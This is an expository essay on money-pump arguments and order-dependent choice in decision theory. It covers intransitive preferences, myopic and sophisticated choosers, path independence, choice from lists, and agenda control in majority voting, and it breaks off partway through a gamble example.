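# Money pumps and control of the order of options: how agents with intransitive or order-dependent preferences can be exploited, and what that shows

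## Preferences, cycles and decision trees

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Decision theorists use money pumps to test whether a pattern of preferences is rational. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. She brings A to a dealer, who offers to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She accepts each offer and ends up with the stamp she brought and 30 cents less.

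The idea of a money pump goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed it in 1955 with the story of a professor who keeps paying a dean to swap one contract for another. Philosophers and economists have since disagreed about how the exploitation works once the agent can see it coming, which agents can escape it, and what being exploitable shows about an agent's rationality. Much the same questions arise for steering, which means getting an agent to a chosen outcome by arranging the order of its options, with or without payment. An agent is open to steering if its choices are order-dependent, meaning it chooses differently when the same options come in a different order.

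### Preference, indifference and gaps

An agent's preferences compare pairs of options and are usually defined using the relation "at least as preferred as". An agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A is at least as preferred as B and B is not at least as preferred as A. It is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, if each is at least as preferred as the other. If neither is at least as preferred as the other, the agent has a preferential gap between them. Preferences are complete if they have no gaps.

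Indifference and gaps are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. One way to tell them apart is to make one option slightly worse. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of such arguments, Gustafsson (2022) calls a version of an option a "souring" if it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A souring of A is written A−. The standard souring involves a small loss of money, but anything the agent minds losing would do.

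Someone indifferent between tea and coffee at the same price will choose the tea if the coffee costs a cent more. When there is a gap between two options, such a small change may not settle the choice. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for options that people cannot compare. Learning that losing the panda would also cost her a dollar would not help her decide. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats two options as indifferent by stipulation if making one of them worse, by however little, would always settle the matter. Without some such test, the distinction between gaps and indifference would make no practical difference, because one could relabel every indifference in a well-behaved set of preferences as a gap without making the agent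 any easier to exploit.

Sourings also let an exploiter charge for a trade. Gustafsson assumes that an agent who strictly prefers A to B does so by some margin, so that there is a souring A− with A ≻ A− ≻ B. This rules out the reply that an agent could stay safe by never being willing to pay. For an agent who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, and for whom even the smallest coin is too high a price, Gustafsson suggests charging a chance of losing the coin instead. The exploiter then collects only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

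Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgement that explains a person's choices. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. An agent's preferences then have no gaps, since the agent always ends up choosing something. The distinction matters for experiments, where researchers see the choices and have to infer the judgements.

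### Three ways for transitivity to fail

Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is at least as preferred as B and B is at least as preferred as C, A is at least as preferred as C. For any finite set of options, one can assign each option a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for more preferred options, if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. A cycle makes this impossible, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

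An agent with complete preferences over three options can violate transitivity in three ways.

| Pattern | Preferences | What transitivity would require instead |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cycle | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | A at least as preferred as C |
| Chain with one indifference | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ~ C | C at least as preferred as B |
| Chain with two indifferences | A ≻ B, B ~ C, A ~ C | B at least as preferred as A |

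"Preference cycle", without qualification, means a cycle of strict preferences. Such a cycle has at least three members, because the definition of strict preference rules out preferring both A to B and B to A.

The stamp collector has a strict cycle, so she wants every trade the dealer proposes. Had she been indifferent between A and C, she could have refused the first trade without going against any of her preferences, and the scheme would have stopped there. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives two ways round this. One uses a souring, which is a slightly worse version of an option. Suppose A ≻ B ≻ C and A ~ C. Since the agent prefers A to B by some margin, there is a souring A− that it still prefers to B. Since it is indifferent between A and C, it should prefer C to A−. This gives the strict cycle A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A−. The same method works with two indifferences, but it also needs a souring of C.

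The doubtful step is the claim that making A slightly worse must lead the agent to prefer C. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so the arguments against gaps apply to it. He also grants that the step is a special case of transitivity, which makes it an awkward premise in an argument for transitivity.

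His other approach avoids that premise by using gambles. It involves three events, exactly one of which will happen, and three gambles that pay as follows.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

In all three intransitive patterns, A is strictly preferred to B, B is at least as preferred as C, and C is at least as preferred as A. So gamble 1 gives an outcome at least as preferred as gamble 2's in every event, and a strictly preferred one in event 1. If that is enough reason to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, the same reasoning puts gamble 2 above gamble 3 and gamble 3 above gamble 1. The agent then has a strict cycle over gambles, even if it had none over A, B and C. This seems the better of the two arguments, since someone who doesn't care about an extra dollar on the Boston trip can still accept that they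 should take a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in one.

### How ordinary comparisons produce a cycle

Ordinary tastes can produce cyclic preferences. For example, a tenant can end up with a cycle by comparing three flats on rent, size and location, and preferring whichever of two flats is better on more of these.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
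| Size | B | C | A |
| Location | C | A | B |

Flat A beats B on rent and location, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and location. Each aspect alone gives a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the tenant compares each pair of flats by the number of aspects on which each wins. The Condorcet paradox has the same structure, with majority voting among three groups of voters producing a cycle. Kenneth May gave an early example with three criteria, and in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) he argued that utility theory cannot reflect, even approximately, the preferences people have in many economic situations.

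An agent can have cyclic preferences even if it prefers one option to another only when that option is better on an overwhelming majority of aspects. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz arranges a hundred options and a hundred aspects so that each option beats the one before it on ninety-nine aspects, and the first beats the last on ninety-nine as well.

Cycles also arise when differences too small to notice add up. Gustafsson gives the example of someone choosing between cups of coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and in such cases she prefers less sugar, to keep her intake down. So she prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one. Her rule of going by taste when she can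 taste a difference, and otherwise by health, is simple and not obviously foolish.

A drinker who cares only about taste, and not about health, has preferences that are intransitive but not cyclic. This drinker is indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, but prefers three to one, which is the chain with two indifferences. Whether such preferences can be reasonable is disputed, and the answer does not depend on how natural they are.

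### Decision trees and styles of choice

Whether the coffee drinker is harmed depends on how she responds to a series of offers. Decision theorists draw such a series as a tree. Each point where the agent must choose is a choice node, the branches leaving it are the options available there, and each end point represents what the agent ends up with. Some trees also contain chance nodes, where an event outside the agent's control determines which branch the agent follows. Unless stated otherwise, the agent knows the whole tree from the start and its preferences don't change.

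Suppose the drinker is holding a cup with one lump. A waiter offers to exchange it for a cup with three. If she accepts, he will then offer to exchange the three-lump cup for one with two. If she refuses the first offer, he goes away.

```
Node 1 --- refuse ---> one lump
   |
   +------ accept ---> Node 2 --- refuse ---> three lumps
                          |
                          +------ accept ---> two lumps
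```

A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the last. At node 1 she compares three lumps with one and takes the three. At node 2 she compares two lumps with three, cannot taste the difference, and takes the two. She ends up with a cup she likes less than the one she was holding when the waiter arrived. This is not yet a money pump, because the waiter has charged her nothing, but he has steered her to a worse cup by choosing the order of his offers.

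A naive chooser looks at the whole tree at the start. She picks a plan whose outcome she finds acceptable and starts to follow it without asking whether she will stick to it. If she aims for three lumps, she accepts the first offer as planned, but she reconsiders at node 2 and still ends up with two lumps.

A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction: she predicts her last choice first and reasons back from it to the present one. At node 2 she would take two lumps over three, so accepting the first offer means ending up with two lumps. Her choice at node 1 is therefore between two lumps and one. She prefers one, and sends the waiter away. She avoids the myopic chooser's loss, but she ends up with one lump even though three were available and she would rather have had three. She cannot get three because she knows she would trade them for two at node 2.

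A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it even when she would otherwise have chosen differently. If her plan is to get three lumps, she accepts the first offer and refuses the second, though without the plan she would have accepted both.

It is less clear how she settles on that plan. She can choose between any two cups, but when all three are available, there is always another cup she prefers to the one she is considering. Rabinowicz points out that preferences between pairs need not determine what is worth choosing from a larger set. He calls a cycle benign if the agent can still make a justified choice from all its members together, and vicious if it cannot. The resolute chooser can therefore justify adopting a plan if her cycle is benign, but not if it is vicious.

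At node 2, the sophisticated chooser compares only the two cups she can still have. She relies on separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. On the most straightforward version of resolute choice, a plan made at node 1 can make it rational to refuse a cup the agent would otherwise prefer, so separability is false.

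## How whoever sets the order can set the outcome

The waiter in the coffee example got a myopic drinker to accept a worse cup by choosing which cup to offer first. Sequential elimination is a more general version of his method. A controller sets only the order in which an agent considers the options. The agent compares the first two and discards one, then compares the one she kept with the next, and continues until she has considered every option.

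Suppose a myopic chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She always ends up with whichever option comes last. There are only three orders to consider, because it makes no difference which of the first two she sees first. If she starts with A and B, she keeps A and then gives it up for C. If she starts with B and C, she keeps B and then gives it up for A. If she starts with A and C, she keeps C and then gives it up for B.

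A sophisticated chooser starts with the last comparison and reasons back. When C comes last, she knows that she would swap A for C but would keep B. Her first choice, between A and B, therefore decides whether she ends up with C or B, and she chooses B because she prefers it to C. The same reasoning applies to the other orders, so she always ends up with the option she prefers to the last one.

| First comparison | Comes last | Myopic chooser gets | Sophisticated chooser gets |
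|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | C | B |
| B and C | A | A | C |
| A and C | B | B | A |

The controller can get either chooser to take any of the three options. To get A chosen, he puts A last for a myopic chooser and B last for a sophisticated one. He needs to know which kind of chooser he has, because a sophisticated chooser will take C if A comes last.

### Steering to a plainly worse option

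Someone who controls the order of four options can lead a myopic chooser to pick one that is worse in every respect than another she has already turned down. This can happen if she prefers whichever option is better in at least two of three aspects, as the tenant did with the flats.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Aspect 2 | B | D | C | A |
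| Aspect 3 | C | A | B | D |

Suppose the controller presents the options in the order B, A, C, D. The chooser gives up B for A, which is better on aspects 1 and 3. She then gives up A for C, which is better on aspects 2 and 3, and C for D, which is better on aspects 1 and 2. She ends up with D, even though B is better than D on all three aspects.

The three rankings come from Philip Straffin's example of three voters. Accurate Democracy's *Agenda Scams & Errors*, a web page on the manipulation of meetings, uses his example to show that any of the four options can win. For each option, the table gives an order that makes it win and what a sophisticated chooser would end up with.

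| Order | Myopic chooser gets | Sophisticated chooser gets |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | D | A |
| C, B, A, D | A | A |
| A, C, B, D | B | A |
| B, A, D, C | C | B |

In the first of these orders, the sophisticated chooser knows that she would swap C for D at the end, but would not swap A or B for D. If she is holding A or B when C comes up, she keeps it, because taking C would leave her with D. She will therefore end up with whichever of A and B she picks first, so she picks A.

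A controller could still get her to take C, with the order B, D, C, A, but no order would get her to take D. Osborne (2025) shows more generally, in *Sequential pairwise voting*, that when forward-looking voters eliminate options one after another, they never end up with an option that is worse for everyone than some other option. The result also applies to a single agent who goes by the majority of aspects. Horan (2021) explains in *Agendas in legislative decision-making* that the outcome of forward-looking voting depends only on which option the majority prefers in each pair, so aspects can take the place of voters.

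For myopic choosers, late options generally have an advantage because they have fewer rivals to beat. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, shows that if all the options lie on one cycle, each of them wins in some order, but the first two options compared never win. Either one would have to beat every other option, and in a cycle every option loses to at least one other. Miller also points out that with four options, the chooser makes only three of the six possible comparisons, so she may never find out that her preferences are cyclic.

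The controller's power also depends on the procedure. Suppose he had to sort the four options into two pairs and then match the two winners against each other. The final winner would have to beat two other options. A and B each beat two, but C and D each beat only one, so even a myopic chooser could not end up with D.

### Path independence

An agent is safe from this kind of steering if her choice stays the same however someone divides up the options. The economist Charles Plott studied this condition, known as path independence, in the early 1970s. Let C(S) stand for the options an agent would be content to choose from a set S (it has nothing to do with option C). Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, examined several sets of axioms for the condition, which one can write as

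C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

Under this condition, choosing from everything at once gives the same result as choosing from each part and then choosing among the winners. A myopic agent with a preference cycle cannot satisfy it. The three orders at the start of this section divide the same three options differently and give three different results, at most one of which can match what the agent would choose from the whole set.

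An agent who always chooses the best options according to a complete and transitive ranking satisfies path independence, because however the options are divided into groups, whatever is best overall is also best in its own group. If she always chooses exactly one option, path independence also implies that she is maximising a strict ranking. But if she may accept several options, her choices can be path independent without following any complete and transitive ranking.

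For example, suppose a tenant always shortlists the cheapest flat and the largest one. She sees three flats: one is cheap and small, one is expensive and large, and one is in between on both counts. She shortlists the small flat and the large one. Shortlisting from separate groups first wouldn't change her final shortlist, because the cheapest flat overall is also the cheapest in its group, and likewise for the largest. But no ranking could produce her choices. If she sees only the middle flat and one of the others, she shortlists both, because one is cheaper and the other larger. A ranking would therefore have to put all three flats level, and then the middle flat would belong on the full shortlist.

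Path independence protects this tenant only if she can keep a whole shortlist. If a letting agent makes her drop one flat after each comparison, she might choose the middle flat over the small one, and then over the large one. Each choice is acceptable to her when she makes it, but she ends up with the one flat she would have rejected if she had compared all three together.

### Choosing from a list

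Plott's condition applies to sets, which have no order. The economists Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant instead modeled choice from lists. In their model, an agent chooses one option from every possible list, and may choose differently when the same options appear in a different order.

Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, adapt path independence to this setting and call the result partition independence. Cut a list in two at any point, let the agent choose from each part, and then let her choose between the two winners, keeping them in their original order. She satisfies the axiom if the result is always what she would have chosen from the whole list. If c(L) is her choice from a list L, and L₁ followed by L₂ makes up the whole list, then

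c(L₁, L₂) = c(c(L₁), c(L₂)).

They prove that an agent satisfies this axiom if and only if her choices fit a complete and transitive ranking in which she always takes a top-ranked option and settles ties by position. At each level of the ranking, she either always takes the first of the tied options or always takes the last.

The proof first shows that partition independence holds exactly when removing an option the agent did not choose never changes her choice. Rubinstein and Salant then build a ranking from her choices between pairs. For any two options X and Y, they compare what she takes when X comes first with what she takes when Y comes first. If she takes X both times, X ranks higher. If she takes whichever comes first, or whichever comes last, the two are tied.

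This ranking is transitive. Suppose X ranks above Y, and Y above Z. From the list X, Y, Z, she chooses X, because she would choose Y from the part containing Y and Z, and then X over Y. Removing Y, which she did not choose, cannot change her choice, so she also chooses X from the list X, Z. The same argument works with the list reversed, so X ranks above Z. Similar steps show that ties are transitive and that the "first" and "last" rules never mix within one group of tied options. For a longer list, removing everything except her choice and one other option also leaves her choice unchanged, so the option she chose ranks at least as high as each of the others.

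Partition independence therefore rules out cycles, but order can still affect the choice between tied options. Rubinstein and Salant need a separate axiom, order invariance, to rule out that effect.

Their model also covers the satisficer, a type of chooser that Herbert Simon described in 1955. A satisficer takes the first option that reaches some threshold, or the last one if none does. Suppose a satisficer is looking at flats, which she ranks from best to worst as excellent, good, fair and poor, and she will accept any that is good or better. She takes the good flat if the letting agent shows her that one first, without ever seeing the excellent one, but takes the excellent flat if he starts with that. Her choice depends on the order even though her ranking is transitive.

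The satisficer satisfies partition independence, but the ranking that the theorem recovers from her choices isn't her own, because it has only two levels. All satisfactory flats tie at the top, where the first one shown wins, and all unsatisfactory flats tie below them, where the last one shown wins. To an observer who infers preferences from choices, as the revealed preference view does, she would seem indifferent between the good flat and the excellent one. That observer would not see that the letting agent had harmed her by showing her the good flat first.

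Her threshold limits what the letting agent can do. He can't get her to take the fair flat if there is a good one on the list. But he can get her to take any satisfactory flat by showing it first, and if none is satisfactory, he can get her to take any of them by showing it last.

A person may have good reason to choose in this way, since it takes little memory. Salant's (2011) *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* models a chooser as a simple machine that reads through a list, and measures a choice rule's complexity by the number of internal states the machine needs. To find the best option, the machine has to keep track of the best one so far, which takes almost as many states as there are options. A satisficer only has to remember whether she has found a satisfactory option yet. Salant proves that any rule simpler than maximising a strict ranking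 depends on order.

Businesses can take advantage of controlling the order of options. In the early 1980s, travel agents booked the first flight on the screen about half the time. Smaller airlines accused American and United of manipulating the order of flights in the reservation systems that American and United owned. The US government responded by regulating the displays.

An agent with limited memory can also have cyclic preferences. Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, studies an agent who remembers one option at a time, compares it with the next on her list, and keeps the winner. Her comparisons can follow any pattern, including any cycle. Unlike the myopic choosers above, she arranges the list herself and always uses the same order. If all the options are available before she starts, a controller gains nothing by presenting them in a different order. She loses this protection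 if she has to accept or refuse each option as it arrives.

### Linked judgements

Order can also affect what an agent believes, if her judgements on separate questions are logically connected. The political philosopher Christian List gives the example of someone who is inclined to accept each of the following claims when she considers it on its own.

- Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
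- If they should be free to do so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces youth crime.
- If it reduces youth crime, it is justifiable.
- Compulsory national service is justifiable.

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) describes an agent who considers such claims one at a time. If the claims he has already accepted settle the next one, he follows the logic. Otherwise he follows his inclination. If the two claims about freedom come first, he accepts both and has to conclude that national service is not justifiable. He then accepts that it reduces crime, and has to deny that this would justify it. If the two claims about crime come first, he concludes by equally valid reasoning that national service is justifiable, and ends up denying that young people should be free to decide their own plans.

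List proves that an agent can reach opposite verdicts on a claim under different orders if and only if his inclinations include one consistent group of claims that implies it and another consistent group that implies its negation. This condition is sufficient because whoever sets the order can put either group first. The agent will accept the whole group, since its claims are consistent with one another, and will then have to accept what it implies. The condition is also necessary, because if all his inclinations could be true together, so could everything he inferred from them, and no order could lead him to a contradiction.

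In a milder kind of order-dependence, the agent accepts a claim in one order and leaves it open in another. List shows that when an agent's inclinations are consistent, this happens if and only if they imply something he is not inclined to accept. Suppose he is inclined to accept P, and to accept that P implies Q, but has no inclination either way about Q. He accepts Q if it comes up last, because it follows from what he has already accepted, but leaves it open if it comes up first.

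An individual can avoid both problems by keeping his views consistent and accepting what follows from them, but a group may be unable to, even if every member does so. List, adapting an example from Philip Pettit, imagines three members of a government who all oppose a tax rise and all agree that spending more on education, health and defence together would require one. Each wants to raise spending on a different two of the three. If they vote on spending first, all three increases pass by two votes to one, and the government has to raise taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise and must then turn down whichever increase comes last. An agenda setter who wants more defence spending would therefore put taxes last, and one who opposes more defence spending would put taxes first and defence last.

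List also proves that this problem has no general solution. Suppose a group considers claims in this way, gives every member equal weight, and always reaches a verdict on every claim. Then whatever rule it uses to combine its members' views, the order will change the result for some combination of individually consistent views.

### Majority voting

The best-known result on controlling the order concerns groups that vote on policies. McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) treats policies as points in a space with two or more dimensions, such as the budgets of two programmes. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. There is almost never a policy that beats or ties every other in a majority vote. McKelvey proved that when there is none, a chain of policies leads from any point to any other, with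 a majority preferring each policy to the one before. So a chair who knows the voters' preferences can lead voters who don't look ahead from any policy to any other.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to a much wider range of preferences. The chair can lead the voters to almost any policy, including some that every voter likes less than some other policy, just as an individual, the aspect-counter, can be led from B to D.

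In practice, the chair's power has limits. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that voters may not act on very small differences, and that parliamentary rules often put the existing policy into the last vote, so a new policy has to beat it directly. They also show that moving policy away from the centre of the voters' views is much harder than moving it towards the centre, and can take an impractically long series of votes.

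Forward-looking voters limit the chair more if she has to announce the whole series of proposals in advance than if she can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a chair who prefers w to x, x to y, and y to z. The existing policy is z, and three voters have the following rankings.

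| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

All three voters prefer z to w. If they are myopic, the chair can still get w by proposing y, then x, then w, since a majority prefers each of these to the one before. If they look ahead and she has to fix her proposals in advance, the best she can get is x.

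But if she has three rounds and can choose her proposals as she goes, she gets w again. In the last round, she will propose her favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current one. So if z is still in place by then, she will propose y, and it will pass. Working backwards, the voters can see that keeping z in the first round leads to x in the end, and that accepting y leads to w. A majority prefers w to x, so they accept y. They all prefer z to w, but they can't keep z, because a majority would give it up for y in the last round.

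Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the chair always gets her favourite policy if and only if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer to it. Their result requires a last round. They cite earlier models in which voting can continue indefinitely and the chair has far less power.

The same reasoning applies to a single agent who prefers whichever option is better on most aspects. When the controller had to fix the order of the four options in advance, looking ahead kept the agent from ending up with an option that was worse than another on every aspect. But a controller who can choose each offer in response to the agent's last decision, and can offer the same option more than once, may still be able to lead her to such an option.

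### Steering and pumping

A money pump is a special case of steering in which the agent pays to end up with something she could have kept for free. In Straffin's example, D comes directly below B in all three rankings, so D could be B with a dollar's charge, the souring B−. Suppose the agent owns B, and the controller offers her A, then C, then B−. She accepts each offer for the same reasons as before, and has paid a dollar for the option she started with. In the voting example, w is related to z as D is to B, which suggests how a controller might pump even an agent who looks ahead.

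A satisficer can lose out too. The letting agent can show her the good flat before the excellent one, or offer her a flat at a high rent before offering it at a lower one. But she stops looking once she has a satisfactory flat. Even if she kept considering offers, and paid to move only when she preferred the new flat at its full cost, each move would take her higher in a transitive ranking, so she could never pay to return to where she began. By contrast, the agent with cyclic preferences still prefers A to B after paying a dollar to get B back, so the controller can start again.

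## The standard money pump

Frank Ramsey's remark about exploitation comes from *Truth and Probability*, an essay on belief he wrote in 1926. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it won't. She pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and will get back a dollar whether or not it rains. Ramsey wrote that a "cunning better" could make anyone with inconsistent degrees of belief lose in any event. He argued that such beliefs violate the laws of preference, one of which is transitivity. Someone who violated these laws would choose differently depending on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which Ramsey thought absurd. He had in mind both steering a person's choices and making them lose for certain, but he didn't describe a series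 of trades.

### Three contracts

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) supplied the trades in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, using an example inspired by Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In the example, a cynical head of department offers Mr. S. three jobs.

| Contract | Rank | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

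Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank matters more to him than an extra $500. But he prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 matters more to him than the difference in rank.

In Gustafsson's retelling, the professor starts with contract A, and a dean charges him $20 for each swap.

| Swap | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
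| 3 | B | A | $60 |

The professor now has the contract he started with and $60 less. If his preferences stay the same, the dean can start again. After 84 rounds the professor will have paid $5,040, which is more than the contract pays in a year.

The original story stops short of this. Mr. S. pays $25 to move from assistant to associate professor and another $25 to become a full professor. The story ends as the head of department is proposing the third swap. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) credits Davidson and his co-authors with the first money-pump argument, but Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept. He traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

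The main argument of Davidson and colleagues doesn't depend on trades. They held that a rational choice picks an option only if the chooser prefers no other option to it. Mr. S. can't make such a choice, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. One can reply, as Rabinowicz does for benign cycles, that preferences between pairs don't settle what to choose from all three. That reply doesn't apply to the professor's dealings with the dean, who only ever asks him to choose between two contracts.

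### Stable preferences

The dean's scheme proves nothing if the professor changes his mind between swaps. For example, someone who buys a coat in autumn and sells it at a loss in spring may have wanted it only for the winter. The standard pump therefore assumes that an agent who has exchanged A for C still prefers B to C, an assumption that *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* makes explicit.

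Davidson and colleagues considered the objection that a person might reasonably prefer A to B and B to C now, but C to A later. They replied that A now and A later are different options. If we call them A₁ and A₂, the person's preferences are A₁ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A₂, which is not a cycle.

This reply could explain away too much, because Mr. S. makes his choices at different times and each might come from a momentary ranking that is transitive. If preferences were nothing more than choices, nobody could establish how he ranks more than two options. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested treating preferences as dispositions that last for some time, and choices as evidence of them. The swaps are then evidence that Mr. S. has cyclic preferences, but we should reconsider if we learn that he changed his mind about A and C between swaps.

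### A price the agent will pay

The dean charges for every swap, so he needs the professor to prefer each new contract by a margin of at least $20. A pump can require less by charging only once. The exploiter offers C for A and then B for C without charge, and finally offers A− for B. Only the preference for A over B then needs a margin.

Gustafsson points out that giving money away isn't irrational for an agent who doesn't care about having more of it. The exploiter would have to take something else from her, such as a minute of her time.

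But an agent might refuse to pay even the smallest price to swap B for A. Gustafsson suggests charging her a small chance of losing a coin instead, but this may not work. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, a post on an online forum, objects that arbitrarily small chances need not exist, because the exploiter has to produce them physically. He could toss a coin a hundred times and charge her only if it landed heads every time, which has a chance of less than one in 10³⁰. She could still find that too much to pay for A over B, and some chances are too small for any physical device to produce.

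Such an agent would behave almost exactly like one who was indifferent between all three options, and the post concludes that her intransitivity probably doesn't matter. A commenter points out that, unlike an indifferent agent, she would still choose A over B every time, and would go round the cycle any number of times if the swaps were free. So although she is safe from money pumps, someone who wanted her to end up with B could still steer her there by offering it when she held C and then making no more offers. By her own standards this would do her very little harm, since she wouldn't have paid even a tiny chance of a coin to prevent it.

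### Options that can follow one another

The professor holds contract C for only a few minutes, and his preferences about which job to do for years don't determine how much he values holding a contract briefly. If he had to work for a term under each contract before the next swap, he would have paid $60 for a varied year, and might think it money well spent. Similarly, someone might prefer living in Rome to living in Paris but refuse to move to Rome for a week on the way to somewhere else. So an agent with cyclic preferences over lasting states won't necessarily accept a series of brief stays in them, or regret it if she does.

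An exploiter can avoid this problem by trading claims to the same future period. If all three contracts start in September and the swaps take place on one afternoon in May, the professor will work under only one of them. If he cares only about his job and his money, he ends up worse off than if he had refused every offer. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If the professor enjoyed haggling with the dean, the haggling would be part of the outcome, and he would have got something for his $60.

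Some cycles contain preferences that no trade could test. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a person can stay at home, go to Rome or go mountaineering. She prefers staying at home to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But she prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only two options, because staying would then make her a coward. Staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative was Rome, so these preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose she also prefers mountaineering to the outcome of staying at home when Rome was the only alternative. That would complete a cycle, but nobody can offer her that choice, because once she could go mountaineering, Rome would no longer be the only alternative.

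Gustafsson replies that she can reasonably care about being a coward, but not about the list of alternatives as such. She really prefers mountaineering to staying at home without being a coward, and he holds that she could face that choice. His reply makes the pump possible again, but only by limiting what a rational agent may care about.

### Treating each offer alone

So far the professor has been a myopic chooser, but planning the whole series wouldn't necessarily save him. Suppose he is a naive chooser instead, and only the last swap costs anything, so that he could end up with A, B, C or A−.

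For each of these outcomes, there is another he prefers, so he can't pick the best. Gustafsson considers a more lenient rule, which rejects an option only if the agent prefers some other option both to it and to everything it beats. The rule rejects A−, because the professor prefers A both to A− and to B, the only outcome that A− beats. It permits A, B and C, so the professor may plan to get B and accept the first two swaps. When the dean then offers him A− for B, A is no longer available, so the rule no longer rejects A−. He prefers A− to B, so he takes it.

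An agent who predicted her own later choices would refuse one of the swaps, so exploiting her requires a different series of offers. The professor's loss also proves little if the dean kept the later offers secret, since a perfectly rational person can lose to someone who knows more. The scheme counts against the professor's preferences only if it works when he knows all of it in advance.

*On Money Pumps* (2001) shows that an agent whose behaviour satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions can still be invulnerable to money pumps.

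### Indifference and small bonuses

The dean's scheme, like the stamp dealer's, fails if his victim is indifferent between A and C. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless thought that indifference had to be transitive. They imagined a row of options in which each seems exactly as good as the next, but the first is clearly better than the last. They argued that someone who really considers neighbouring options equal will go from the first to the last by a series of equal swaps, which is inconsistent with believing that the first is better.

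The coffee drinker who cares only about taste, and can't taste a difference of one lump, is in this position. She might swap three lumps for two, then two for one, and then pay to have three again. But she is indifferent about the first two swaps, so she could just as well refuse them.

The waiter gives her a reason to swap by paying her a cent to take two lumps instead of three, and another cent to take one instead of two. He then charges her three cents to go back to three lumps, which she pays because she can taste the difference between one lump and three. She ends up with the coffee she started with and one cent less.

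Gustafsson's souring method turns the bonuses into costs. Suppose three lumps cost two cents, two lumps cost one cent, and one lump is free. She prefers one lump to two because it is cheaper and tastes the same, and she prefers two lumps to three for the same reason. But she also prefers three lumps to one, because the better taste is worth the two cents to her, so her strict preferences form a cycle.

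As with Austin and Boston, the method assumes a special case of transitivity, namely that a cent will always decide between cups the drinker is otherwise indifferent between. This is plausible for her because she can count cents even though she can't taste one lump of sugar, and she has no other reason to choose either cup.

### Gambles instead of bonuses

In 1987 Schumm tried another approach, which Mongin (2012) describes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Schumm's agent compares objects on three dimensions and has the same intransitive pattern of preferences on each. Most agents with intransitive indifference needn't have it on all three dimensions, so the argument covers few of them. Gustafsson derives a strict cycle using three gambles, which replace the dimensions with events, so he needs only three options.

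Suppose the waiter will roll a die to decide how many lumps the coffee drinker gets, and offers her these gambles.

| | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

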